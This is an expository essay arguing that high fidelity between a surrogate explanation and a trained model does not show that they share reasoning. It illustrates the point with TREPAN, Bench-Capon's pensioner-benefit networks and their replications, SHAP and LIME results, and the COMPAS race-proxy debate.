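# Fidelity and its limits: why matching a model's outputs does not show that an explanation uses the same reasoning

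## What fidelity measures and what it is taken to show

Fidelity is the usual measure of an explanation that takes the form of a second, simpler model. An engineer builds a short list of rules or a small decision tree to approximate a trained model whose workings nobody can follow, then counts how often the two give the same output. Neural network researchers were using this measure in the 1990s, and it is still common. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical applications, defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates a model's predictions and calls it crucial for trust. People often conclude from a high score that the rules give the model's own reasons, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

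### Trained networks and extracted rules

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a value on. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples with known answers until the network's outputs come close to those answers. The trained network may be very good at identifying patients with heart disease, but everything it has learned is stored in the weights, and a doctor can learn almost nothing from reading them.

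In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gave two reasons for wanting a readable version of a network. Designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions if they are to have confidence in it, and a network may have picked up a relationship in the data that no scientist had noticed. Researchers could train a readable model directly on the data, but networks predicted better on many problems. So they turned to rule extraction, which derives if-then rules from a trained network. The network is called the target model, and the rules, or any simpler model offered in its place, are called the surrogate.

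Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, describes two main ways to extract rules from a neural network. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and look only for rules that lead from its inputs to its outputs.

Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN is a pedagogical method. It submits inputs to the network, including artificial ones it generates, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a class) to fit them. At each step, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each point in the tree by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree, then expands the point with the largest product. On four data sets, trees with at most 15 internal questions agreed with their networks on between 85.7% of test examples (a DNA-classification task) and 95.9% (congressional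 voting records). TREPAN does not use the network's weights, which Craven and Shavlik considered an advantage because the program could then work on any kind of opaque model.

### The formula, and how it differs from accuracy

In general form, with inputs x drawn from a distribution p(x):

fidelity = 1 − 𝔼[ℓ(E(x), B(x))]

Here x is a single input, such as one patient's record, and p(x) describes which inputs occur and how often. B is the target model (the black box), E is the surrogate offered as an explanation, and B(x) and E(x) are their outputs on x. The loss ℓ compares the two outputs and is 0 when they match and at most 1 when they do not. 𝔼 is the average over inputs from p(x). With yes-or-no outputs, the loss is either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the share of matching predictions. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*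 (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for yes-or-no outputs. For numerical outputs, it uses the gap between the two predictions as a fraction of the larger one.

Replacing B(x) with the correct answer, h(x), makes the same formula measure the surrogate's accuracy. Bewley compares fidelity and accuracy this way in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, following Zhou, who had noticed that they can conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, a rule that copies the error gains fidelity but loses accuracy, and correcting the error does the reverse. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It had gone unnoticed even though the standard checklist for extracted rules included both criteria and several groups had found that their rules generalised better than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would reduce their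 accuracy to the network's level.

Zhou resolved the conflict between fidelity and accuracy by asking what the rules are for. If they are meant to be a readable replacement for the network, only accuracy matters, and the reverse is true if they are meant to help people understand the network. Bewley adds that in the second case a surrogate that outperforms the model is a bad result, because it may hide the model's limitations. This seems right, but Zhou describes the second aim as understanding the "working mechanism" of trained networks, and then measures success by how well the rules replicate the network's behaviour. The formula has no term for a mechanism. It uses only the outputs of B and E, whether the rules came from queries or from the weights.

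A surrogate can score high on fidelity and still miss what makes the model good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate (a weighted sum of the inputs) to the network's predictions. Fit was measured by R², the share of the variation in a set of numbers that a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. Some shortfall from the ordinary linear model was expected, because linear regression already finds the best linear fit to its training data, so the size of the drop matters more than the fact that there was one. The network's advantage over a linear model lay in the small part of its behaviour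 that the surrogate missed.

Eshbaugh also ran the comparison on Californian house prices, training only on the middle 80% of districts by income. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth, even though the network became less accurate in the richest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle districts, but better than the network in the richest tenth.

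### Mechanism and persuasiveness

Fidelity is easy to confuse with two other properties, mechanistic faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if its steps correspond to the steps the target model carries out, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Some papers define fidelity as a match with a model's reasoning, but researchers nearly always measure a surrogate's fidelity by comparing outputs. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "fidelity" for the alignment between an explanation and a model's internal mechanisms. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, likewise defines fidelity as reflecting the model's "true reasoning". For surrogates, however, it lists 34 publications that compare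 the surrogate's outputs with the original model's and 3 that compare how the two models arrive at them.

Part of the reason must be that outputs are easy to compare, whereas there is no settled way to measure whether an explanation uses the same reasoning as the model. Suppose a model labels a film review negative if it contains either "awful" or "dreadful", and a review contains both. An explanation that points only to "awful" looks good if we test it by deleting every other word, because the label stays the same. It looks bad if we delete only "awful", because the label still doesn't change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established tests of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes agreement on predictions, agreement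 on which inputs drive them, and shared internal mechanisms, and warns that two models can agree on predictions without agreeing on which inputs drive them.

Plausibility is even weaker evidence than fidelity that an explanation uses the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The worry is greater with language models because they write well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss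 the computations that influenced the output. Fidelity at least guards against this, because a persuasive rule list that predicts the model badly will get a bad score.

### What goes into the average

Fidelity is an average, so it depends on which cases are included. Suppose each of 1,000 cases has two yes-or-no features. The surrogate answers "yes" only when feature 1 is present, and the target model answers "yes" only when feature 2 is present. The two features match in 980 cases, so fidelity is 98% over the full set but 0% over the other 20 cases. In a population where the features differed half the time, the same surrogate would have a fidelity of 50%.

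Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, states that overall disagreement is the average of the disagreement in each region of the input space, weighted by the share of the test distribution that falls there. An explanation can therefore fit a small region very badly without raising the average much. Burger trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 locations where it gave the two classes almost equal probability, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared gap between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109, about double, close to the chosen points. The surrogates were supposed to explain the network at those points, but only about 4% of inputs from Burger's test distribution would fall that close to them. The poorly fitted region can also be a group of people. *The Road to Explainability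 is Paved with Bias* (2022) gives an example in which a linear explanation fits a model's decisions well for one group and poorly for another.

When a model acts rather than classifies, its surrogate can change the distribution of inputs. A decision tree that imitates a driving program but steers slightly differently will end up in places the original never visited, where nobody has compared the two. Bewley recalls an experiment in which the largest trees matched driving programs on over 99.9% of unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

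Lopsided outputs can also inflate fidelity. If a model answers "no" to 95% of applications, a rule that always answers "no", ignoring the application, has 95% fidelity. Computing fidelity separately for each output reveals the problem, because the rule matches all of the model's "no" answers and none of its "yes" answers. Another option is to measure improvement over a constant guess. Burger does this with a skill score, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's disagreement with the model to a reference predictor's disagreement with it. If the reference always answers "no", the constant rule scores 0, and a surrogate with 97% fidelity scores 1 − 0.03/0.05, or 0.4.

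### The inference from outputs to reasoning

The step from a high score to a claim about reasons can be written as a short argument:

1. The surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs.
2. So close a match would be unlikely unless the two used the same reasoning.
3. So, probably, they use the same reasoning.

Fidelity measures the first premise but does not bear on the second, on which the argument mainly depends. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature implicitly relies on a stronger version of the second premise, which they named the Model Assumption but do not endorse. It states that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process". If two deterministic models follow the same steps, their outputs will match, so a mismatch proves that the surrogate is not a complete and exact account of the model. Fidelity is valuable for finding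 such mismatches. But inferring shared reasoning from matching outputs requires the converse, and rules A and B are a counterexample because they reach the same output by different steps on 980 of 1,000 cases.

The second premise is only a claim about likelihood, though, so a single counterexample does not refute it. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the match would be if the reasoning were different. Suppose an auditor knows that the target follows either rule A or rule B, which disagree on 2% of cases, and finds that rule A matches the target on 50 random cases. If the target follows A, that result was certain. If it follows B, the result had a probability of 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. The 50 matches therefore multiply the odds in favour of A by less than three. A run of 300 matches would multiply them by about 430, because a case on which the rules disagree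 would almost certainly have come up by then. If the rules agree on every case in the population, the multiplier stays at 1 however many cases the auditor tests.

Lopsided outputs weaken the premise too. Two rules that each output "no" 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will agree on about 90.5% of cases by chance. Surrogates are also built to match the model. TREPAN, for example, grows its tree wherever the tree and network still disagree, so it is designed to produce a close match, whatever reasoning the tree uses. Dembinsky and colleagues argue more generally that once an explanation method optimises for a measure, that measure may no longer be a reliable check on the result.

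The premise is sometimes reasonable. If a short rule predicts a model's outputs across thousands of varied inputs, and the testers varied the features independently of one another, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the inputs also test the obvious rival explanations. But the support then comes from how the testers chose the inputs and which rivals they thought of, and the fidelity percentage reports neither.

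### Three grades of agreement

A match between a surrogate and its target rules out more when it covers more inputs. The weakest kind is agreement on a sample, which is all that a test set can show directly. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of examples from "probabilistic fidelity" over a whole distribution. Results on a random sample can still support conclusions about the distribution. If a surrogate disagreed with its target on more than 1% of the distribution, it would have less than a 5% chance of matching the target on all of 300 fresh random tests.

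Now suppose the 20 awkward cases are removed and features 1 and 2 always occur together in the world. Rules A and B then agree on every input anyone will ever submit, but they still read different features. The only way to tell them apart is to intervene by constructing an input that has one feature without the other.

The strongest grade is functional equivalence, or agreement on all possible inputs, which some methods of exact rule extraction achieve. Even functionally equivalent procedures can reach their answers by different reasoning. For example, one person might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time to get 5,050, while another uses the formula n(n+1)/2, multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. The two methods provably agree for every whole number n, but the first takes 99 additions and the second takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. If the first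 person skips the step that adds 57, the answer becomes 4,993, but the second person has no such step to skip. Because the answers are normally the same, one has to look at the working or interfere with it to find out which method someone used.

A high score shows that the surrogate predicts the target model's outputs on inputs like those in the test. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a lender can use the rule list to forecast how many of next month's applications a model will refuse, provided next month's applicants resemble last month's. Whether the model uses feature 1 or feature 2 does not affect the forecast, but it does matter to an applicant who has only one of them.

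## A benefits rule and the networks that learned only part of it

In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) trained neural networks on decisions that followed a rule he had written himself. Because he knew the rule, he could check whether a network that produced the right answers had also learned the right rationale, meaning the conditions that determine a decision. Some researchers hoped that networks could handle "open texture", the vagueness of legal concepts at their edges, by learning from past cases without a lawyer's help. Critics objected that networks produce answers without reasons, and one reply was that people could find the reasons by examining the trained network. A real area of law would have been a poor test of that reply, because where experts do not fully understand the law, they cannot judge whether a network has learned it correctly.

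### The benefit and the three networks

The invented benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
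5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions depend on 12 facts, five of them about contributions. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to each case to see whether they would spoil the results. A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which met every condition. The other 1,200 formed six groups of 200, one for each condition. Each case failed its group's condition, and the program filled in the remaining facts at random.

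Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the inputs and the output). On 2,000 new cases of the same kind they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, which he thought might be acceptable even in a legal application.

Bench-Capon then tested age by itself, using made-up claimants who met the other five conditions. He varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. A network that followed the rule would refuse women under 60 and men under 65 and accept everyone older. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted claimants of almost any age, including young children, and sex made no difference. The three-layer network responded to age and sex, but its threshold was far too low, and it put 15 years between men and women instead of 5. It was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test.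 When he varied distance in the same way, all three networks accepted every claimant, whether the patient was an in-patient or an out-patient.

### Why four conditions do almost as well as six

The networks could ignore two conditions and still score about 99% because a case that fails one condition usually fails others too. Bench-Capon assumed, as a rough figure, that a claimant with random facts fails any given condition half the time. A network that checks four conditions but ignores age and distance correctly refuses the 800 cases built to fail one of the four. Of the 400 cases built to fail on age or distance, half also fail the first of the four conditions, half of the rest fail the second, and so on through the fourth. The network therefore refuses 375 of them and wrongly accepts 25. It also accepts all 1,200 valid claims, so it makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases and is right about 98.95%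 of the time.

On the same assumption, a network that checks k of the six conditions wrongly accepts 200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ cases:

| Conditions checked | Invalid claims accepted (of 1,200) | Accuracy over all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |
| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |

To remove this overlap, Bench-Capon tested the networks on cases in which every invalid claim failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. A network that had fully learned only four of the six conditions would score higher. If half the test cases were valid claims, as in a later replication, it would accept all of them and reject four-sixths of the invalid ones, scoring 83.3%.

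He then trained new networks on 2,400 single-failure cases. The three-layer network never got much above 80% on the single-failure test, but the other two reached 97.91% and 98.08%. Their rationale was better but still imperfect. The retrained network accepted women from 45 and men from 50, 15 years too early, but the gap between the sexes was now the correct five years. It handled distance almost exactly for in-patients but began accepting out-patients at about 40 miles instead of 50. On the ordinary test, the new one-layer network scored 99.25%, the same as its predecessor, so that score did not reflect the change.

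### The rule as an explanation of the network

Bench-Capon measured the network's accuracy rather than the rule's fidelity to the network. In his experiment the two are equal, because the rule determines the correct answers. If the network is 99.25% accurate, the rule matches its outputs on 99.25% of cases.

Suppose a benefits office published the six conditions as an explanation of how its network decides claims. The conditions would be the surrogate, the network would be the target model, and fidelity would be 99.25%. The explanation would still be false, because claimants would believe that their age and their distance from the hospital count, when the network would accept them at almost any age and any distance if they met the other conditions.

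Computing fidelity separately for the network's acceptances and refusals does not help here, because with 15 mismatches in 2,000 cases, the rule must match at least 98.5% of each. Reading the 15 mismatches would have been more useful, because if the network had ignored only age and distance, every one would have been a claim that failed those conditions and no others.

A second explanation, that the network checks only the other four conditions, would have almost as high a fidelity. By Bench-Capon's arithmetic, the four-condition rule differs from the six-condition rule on about 1.05% of ordinary cases, and the six-condition rule differs from the network on 0.75%. The four-condition rule therefore differs from the network on at most 1.8% of cases, so its fidelity is at least 98.2%. This explanation is also wrong, because the network did worse on single-failure cases than a four-condition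 rule would.

Steging, Schomaker and Verheij warn in *The XAI Paradox* that if a system's reasoning is unsound, an explanation drawn from it will be unsound too, and they name rule extraction as one of the methods at risk. This is true of a faithful explanation, which would be useful because it would reveal the fault. The six conditions are more worrying because they form a sound rule, and anyone who accepted them as the network's rationale would stop looking for the fault.

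### The replication and its dedicated tests

Nearly thirty years later, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with current software. They added training sets of 50,000 cases, in case 2,400 had simply been too few, and repeated every run 50 times on freshly generated data. They also turned Bench-Capon's probing into a general method with three steps:

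1. Measure the model's accuracy on an ordinary test, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the field to design a dedicated test set for each condition of interest.
3. Compare the model's answers on each dedicated set with the answers that the condition requires.

They liken this to unit testing, in which a programmer checks one component of a program at a time. Their age-and-sex test has 40,000 claimants who meet the other five conditions, so the age condition alone settles each case. The distance test does the same for distance and patient status. A network that accepted everyone would score 42.5% on the first and 50% on the second. The results for networks with one hidden layer were as follows:

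| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age-and-sex test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.4% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

Training on twenty times as much ordinary data improved the dedicated scores, but they stayed far below the 99.8% on the ordinary test. A network could score about 99.8% on that test without using age or distance. In the replication's data, a random claimant has four or more paid contributions with probability 6/32, and has little enough capital about 30% of the time. The chance of meeting conditions 2 to 5 by luck is therefore about 0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.4%. Only one case in six was built to fail on age or distance, so a rule that left out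 both conditions would get about 1.4% of those cases wrong, or 0.23% of all cases, and score 99.77%.

The last two rows of the table show that, on ordinary cases, the six-condition rule fits the network trained on ordinary data slightly better than the one trained on single-failure data (99.8% against 99.64%). An auditor who used fidelity on these cases to decide which network follows the rule would choose the wrong one.

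Networks this small can learn the difficult conditions, age and distance, when mistakes about them add enough to the training error. Steging and colleagues showed this with a simpler benefit that had only those two conditions and no irrelevant inputs. Networks trained on it scored about 98% or more on both dedicated tests, even when they had learned from ordinary cases. In the full problem, the other four conditions nearly always gave the right answer, so mistakes about age and distance added little to the training error.

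*Responsible AI* (Rijsbosch, 2021), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen, extended the dedicated tests to all six conditions. Networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored from about 50% on distance to about 89% on absence from the UK, and had learned none of the six completely. Saying that they learned four conditions and missed two therefore overstates what they learned. Larger networks reached only about 80% on the single-failure test, and removing all the irrelevant inputs raised the score to about 85%.

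How much this would matter in a benefits office depends on who applies. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, call the ordinary data more realistic because its makers controlled so little of it. Bench-Capon had tended towards the opposite view. He expected real invalid claims to fail narrowly, on one or two conditions, because people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it. He added that this assumes claimants have some idea of the rules. His view seems more plausible for a benefit like this, since few people who are both unmarried and far too young would apply. If he is right, the score of 72% to 77% is a better guide to the networks' performance in use than the 99%.

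### A real statute with 1,024 possible cases

Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with a real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage they have caused. Their version has ten yes-or-no facts and so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases, of which 112 carry a duty to repair. One requirement is that the act be imputable to the person, through fault or through a cause for which they are answerable by law or common opinion. (The paper's formulas swap the labels for imputability and unlawfulness, but the make-up of its test sets follows the statute.)

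When the training data covered all the possible cases, the networks with one and two hidden layers got every case right. The researchers then trained networks on 500 cases, about 35% of the possible cases. These networks still scored between 98% and 99% on the ordinary test. The dedicated test for imputability uses the 128 cases that meet every other requirement, and in 16 of them the act is not imputable. The networks scored between 91.22% and 94.38% on this test, compared with the 87.5% they would have scored by treating every act as imputable.

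The paper also reports that the three-layer network's mean output on non-imputable cases was 0.875, and concludes that the network wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of them. This is inconsistent with the paper's reported accuracy of 91.45% on 128 cases, which means about 11 errors. The network made no mistakes on imputable cases, so all 11 fall among the 16 others, an error rate of about 68%. An error rate of 87.5% would mean 14 errors and an accuracy of 89.06%. The figure may come from a single network instead of the average of 50, because 0.875 is 14/16, and the equivalent figure for lawful acts, 0.018, matches one error in the test's 56 such cases. About two-thirds is the safer estimate of the error rate, which is still a serious failure for a network with 98.23% accuracy on the ordinary test.

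A network could neglect imputability, as it could age and distance, and lose little accuracy, because a rule that left it out would be wrong on only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases. The three-layer network agreed with the statute on 96.83% of those cases, so the statute, as an explanation of the network, would have a fidelity of 96.83% over all possible inputs. Testing every input would reveal every disagreement, but averaging the results can still make a neglected requirement look like a minor error.

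### What SHAP and LIME caught and missed

Researchers can look for a neglected condition with dedicated tests or with attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. LIME, one attribution method, alters a single case many times, fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs on the altered versions, and uses the weights as scores. Another method, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. Researchers can average SHAP's scores over many cases.

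In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to networks trained on the hospital benefit. They averaged SHAP scores over 500 ordinary test cases and looked at LIME scores for 120 individual cases. The LIME scores did not contradict the SHAP results. The SHAP scores revealed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Sex and patient status were not among the 20 most influential inputs, and distance scored no higher than the irrelevant numbers.

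The SHAP scores showed no such warning sign for the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Distance and patient status now scored high, and the irrelevant inputs scored low. Sex still scored low, but that did not necessarily indicate a flaw, since sex affects the right answer only for claimants aged 60 to 64. Someone with only the SHAP chart would have concluded that the network's rationale was sound, though the network scored 64.44% on the distance test.

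The SHAP scores may well have been correct. The network probably did use distance, because its score on the distance test had risen from 50% to 64%, but not in the way the rule requires. An attribution measures how much an input influences the output, but does not show the 50-mile threshold or that living nearby should help the spouse of an in-patient and count against the spouse of an out-patient.

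Bench-Capon had met a related difficulty in 1993. He reversed a network, training it to produce the facts of a case from the outcome, and looked for facts whose values moved away from a neutral 0.5. Being the patient's spouse scored 0.995 and absence from the UK 0.016, both very clear signals. Distance scored 0.56 and patient status 0.409, and two irrelevant inputs moved further from 0.5 than sex did. He pointed out that this method could not have revealed the importance of distance and patient status, because either can take any value in a valid claim provided the other matches it. Both would have stayed near 0.5 even if the network had learned the distance condition perfectly.

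SHAP was also falsely reassuring on a second data set. Rijsbosch defined another benefit using simplified conditions for Dutch childcare support and trained networks on 28,000 cases. The best network was right on 98.57% of ordinary cases, but scored 62.85% on the dedicated test for nationality and residence and 69.21% on the one for childcare hours and rates. Yet SHAP showed the network using every relevant input.

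### Who supplies the rule for the test

Bench-Capon accepted the objection that dedicated tests require somebody to know the right rule already. Nothing in the weights of his retrained network suggested that sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant inputs, and he found its effect only because he knew to look at it together with age. Steging, Renooij and Verheij go further, conceding in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* that a model built directly from full knowledge of a field, where available, would beat their networks on performance, rationale and explainability. If an expert can write all the tests, there may be little reason to train the network.

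But experts often know part of a rule, which can be enough to find a fault. A tester who knows that no ten-year-old qualifies for a pensioner's benefit can take a few clearly valid claims, change the age to ten, and find the fault in Bench-Capon's first two networks without knowing the exact age threshold. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule-learning program that used this kind of partial knowledge. After an expert explained why six misclassified claims should fail, the program produced very accurate rules for the hospital benefit, with only the distance threshold slightly off.

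The objection is much weaker when someone is testing whether an explanation fits a model, because they can take the conditions to test from the explanation without knowing the correct law. For each condition in the surrogate, they build cases that meet all the others, vary that one, and compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's. For the six-condition rule and the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, this procedure produces the age and distance tests already described, on which the rule's fidelity falls from 99.8% to 60.22% and 64.44% respectively.

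Tests of this kind will not isolate a condition that the surrogate omits. A surrogate can easily omit one because, by the arithmetic above, doing so lowers its accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes a program called HeRo that learned a highly accurate set of rules from Bench-Capon's data, and those rules did not mention contributions. Someone who used them to explain a network that did check contributions, and built tests from them, would have no reason to vary contributions separately.

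Later work by the Groningen and Utrecht group moves towards less tidy data. *Improving Rationales* adds a fourth step to the method, retraining the model on cases designed around the faults the tests found. Steging and colleagues tried this on artificial cases about the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case had 32 yes-or-no facts grouped into five issues, and a violation required all five. They scored networks on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Networks trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 on the ordinary test, but 93.09 and 94.94 on the dedicated tests for the two most complex issues. Retraining on cases that failed only one issue raised those scores to 98.34 and 99.08, and the ordinary score to 99.90. Retraining also helped when training sets were small, when facts were missing, and when up to about 30% of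 the facts were wrong.

The group has since turned to language models. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2026) describe their reasoning as brittle and offer tests that can be made more complex step by step while the right answer stays unambiguous. The tests keep the main advantage of the 1993 design, which is that the tester knows the rule.

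Real judgments do not come with a known rule, so researchers may ask lawyers to assess an explanation instead. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (2026), experts disagreed with techniques that pick out passages of text as the reasons for how models classify cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models may not have relied on those passages, or they may have relied on them when they should not have. A benefits lawyer would also have rejected the statement that distance from the hospital makes no difference to a claim, even though it accurately described Bench-Capon's first networks.

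## Race in the explanation and race in the model: COMPAS and a bail experiment

Bench-Capon's networks could ignore age because claimants who were too young usually failed some other condition as well. Records about real people contain similar overlaps. In American arrest data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it can act as a proxy feature for them, and they for it. Someone who finds a rule that predicts a model's outputs may therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses race because the rule includes it, or that the model doesn't use race because the rule leaves it out.

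### What ProPublica found in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Jails use it too, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines its accuracy at one in New Mexico. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, collects answers to 137 questions from defendants and their criminal records but does not publish how it calculates the scores. The general recidivism score is meant to predict whether someone will commit another offence within two years. It runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

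In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records to see who had reoffended. Its article *Machine Bias* mainly reported that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score.

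Northpointe disputed the analysis, and people still disagree about whether such a gap makes a score unfair. Among defendants with a medium or high score, similar shares of both groups reoffended (63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants). But anyone can calculate the error rates from the scores, the defendants' race and their later records, without assuming anything about how COMPAS arrives at a score.

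A second finding came closer to such a claim. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, to predict which of 6,172 defendants would get a medium or high score. The features were race, sex, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, whether the person reoffended in the next two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The weight on being black was 0.477, about seven times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. ProPublica summarised this by saying that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other features.

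The 45% figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 who are charged with a felony, have no prior offences and do not reoffend. The formula gives a white man in this group a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score and a black man a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. If both men are instead under 25 and have two prior offences, the chances are 57.9% and 68.9%, and the black man's is only 19% higher.

*Machine Bias* described the regression as a test that "isolated the effect of race" from the other features. The regression is better understood as a check on whether the racial gap remained among otherwise similar defendants. It could not have reconstructed COMPAS's calculation, since one of its inputs is whether the person reoffended after receiving the score. Nor was ProPublica claiming that COMPAS reads a defendant's race from a form, since the same article states that race is not one of the 137 questions.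 "The effect of race" is still a strong phrase, and the result depends on how well the regression adjusted for everything else, especially age.

### How COMPAS depends on age

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treated ProPublica's regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and objected to what people concluded from it. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a fairly accurate surrogate for such a model could contain the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The rule would predict the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. Rudin proposed calling such rules "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to *Machine Bias*, also concluded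 that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

Broad age bands can produce this error. Suppose a score flags only defendants under 21, and that 60% of the black defendants under 25 are under 21, compared with 40% of the white defendants under 25. Within the under-25 band, black defendants are then flagged 1.5 times as often as white defendants. If the regression records age only as a band, it will attribute this difference to race, even though the score uses only age.

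In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out how COMPAS actually uses age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum in which only two inputs, current age and age at first arrest, can lower the total. At any given age, the lowest possible score should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history who has just been arrested for the first time. The lowest scores at each age show how much age alone contributes, and they would lie on a straight line if the guide's equation were exact.

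They lie on a curve that is steepest for the young. The researchers estimate that each extra year of age lowers the raw score for violent reoffending by 0.205 up to about 22, by 0.070 from then to about 35, and by less after that. On these figures, age lowers the raw score by 0.92 between 18 and 24, nearly as much as the 1.09 between 25 and 45. ProPublica's regression put 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds in the same age band. The curve for the general score bends less sharply, falling by 0.056 a year up to 33 and by 0.033 a year from then to about 50.

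Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age component from each score and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. They tried four prediction methods on both the general and the violent score. Adding race reduced the typical error in all eight comparisons, but only by 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so unequal error rates do not show which features a model uses.

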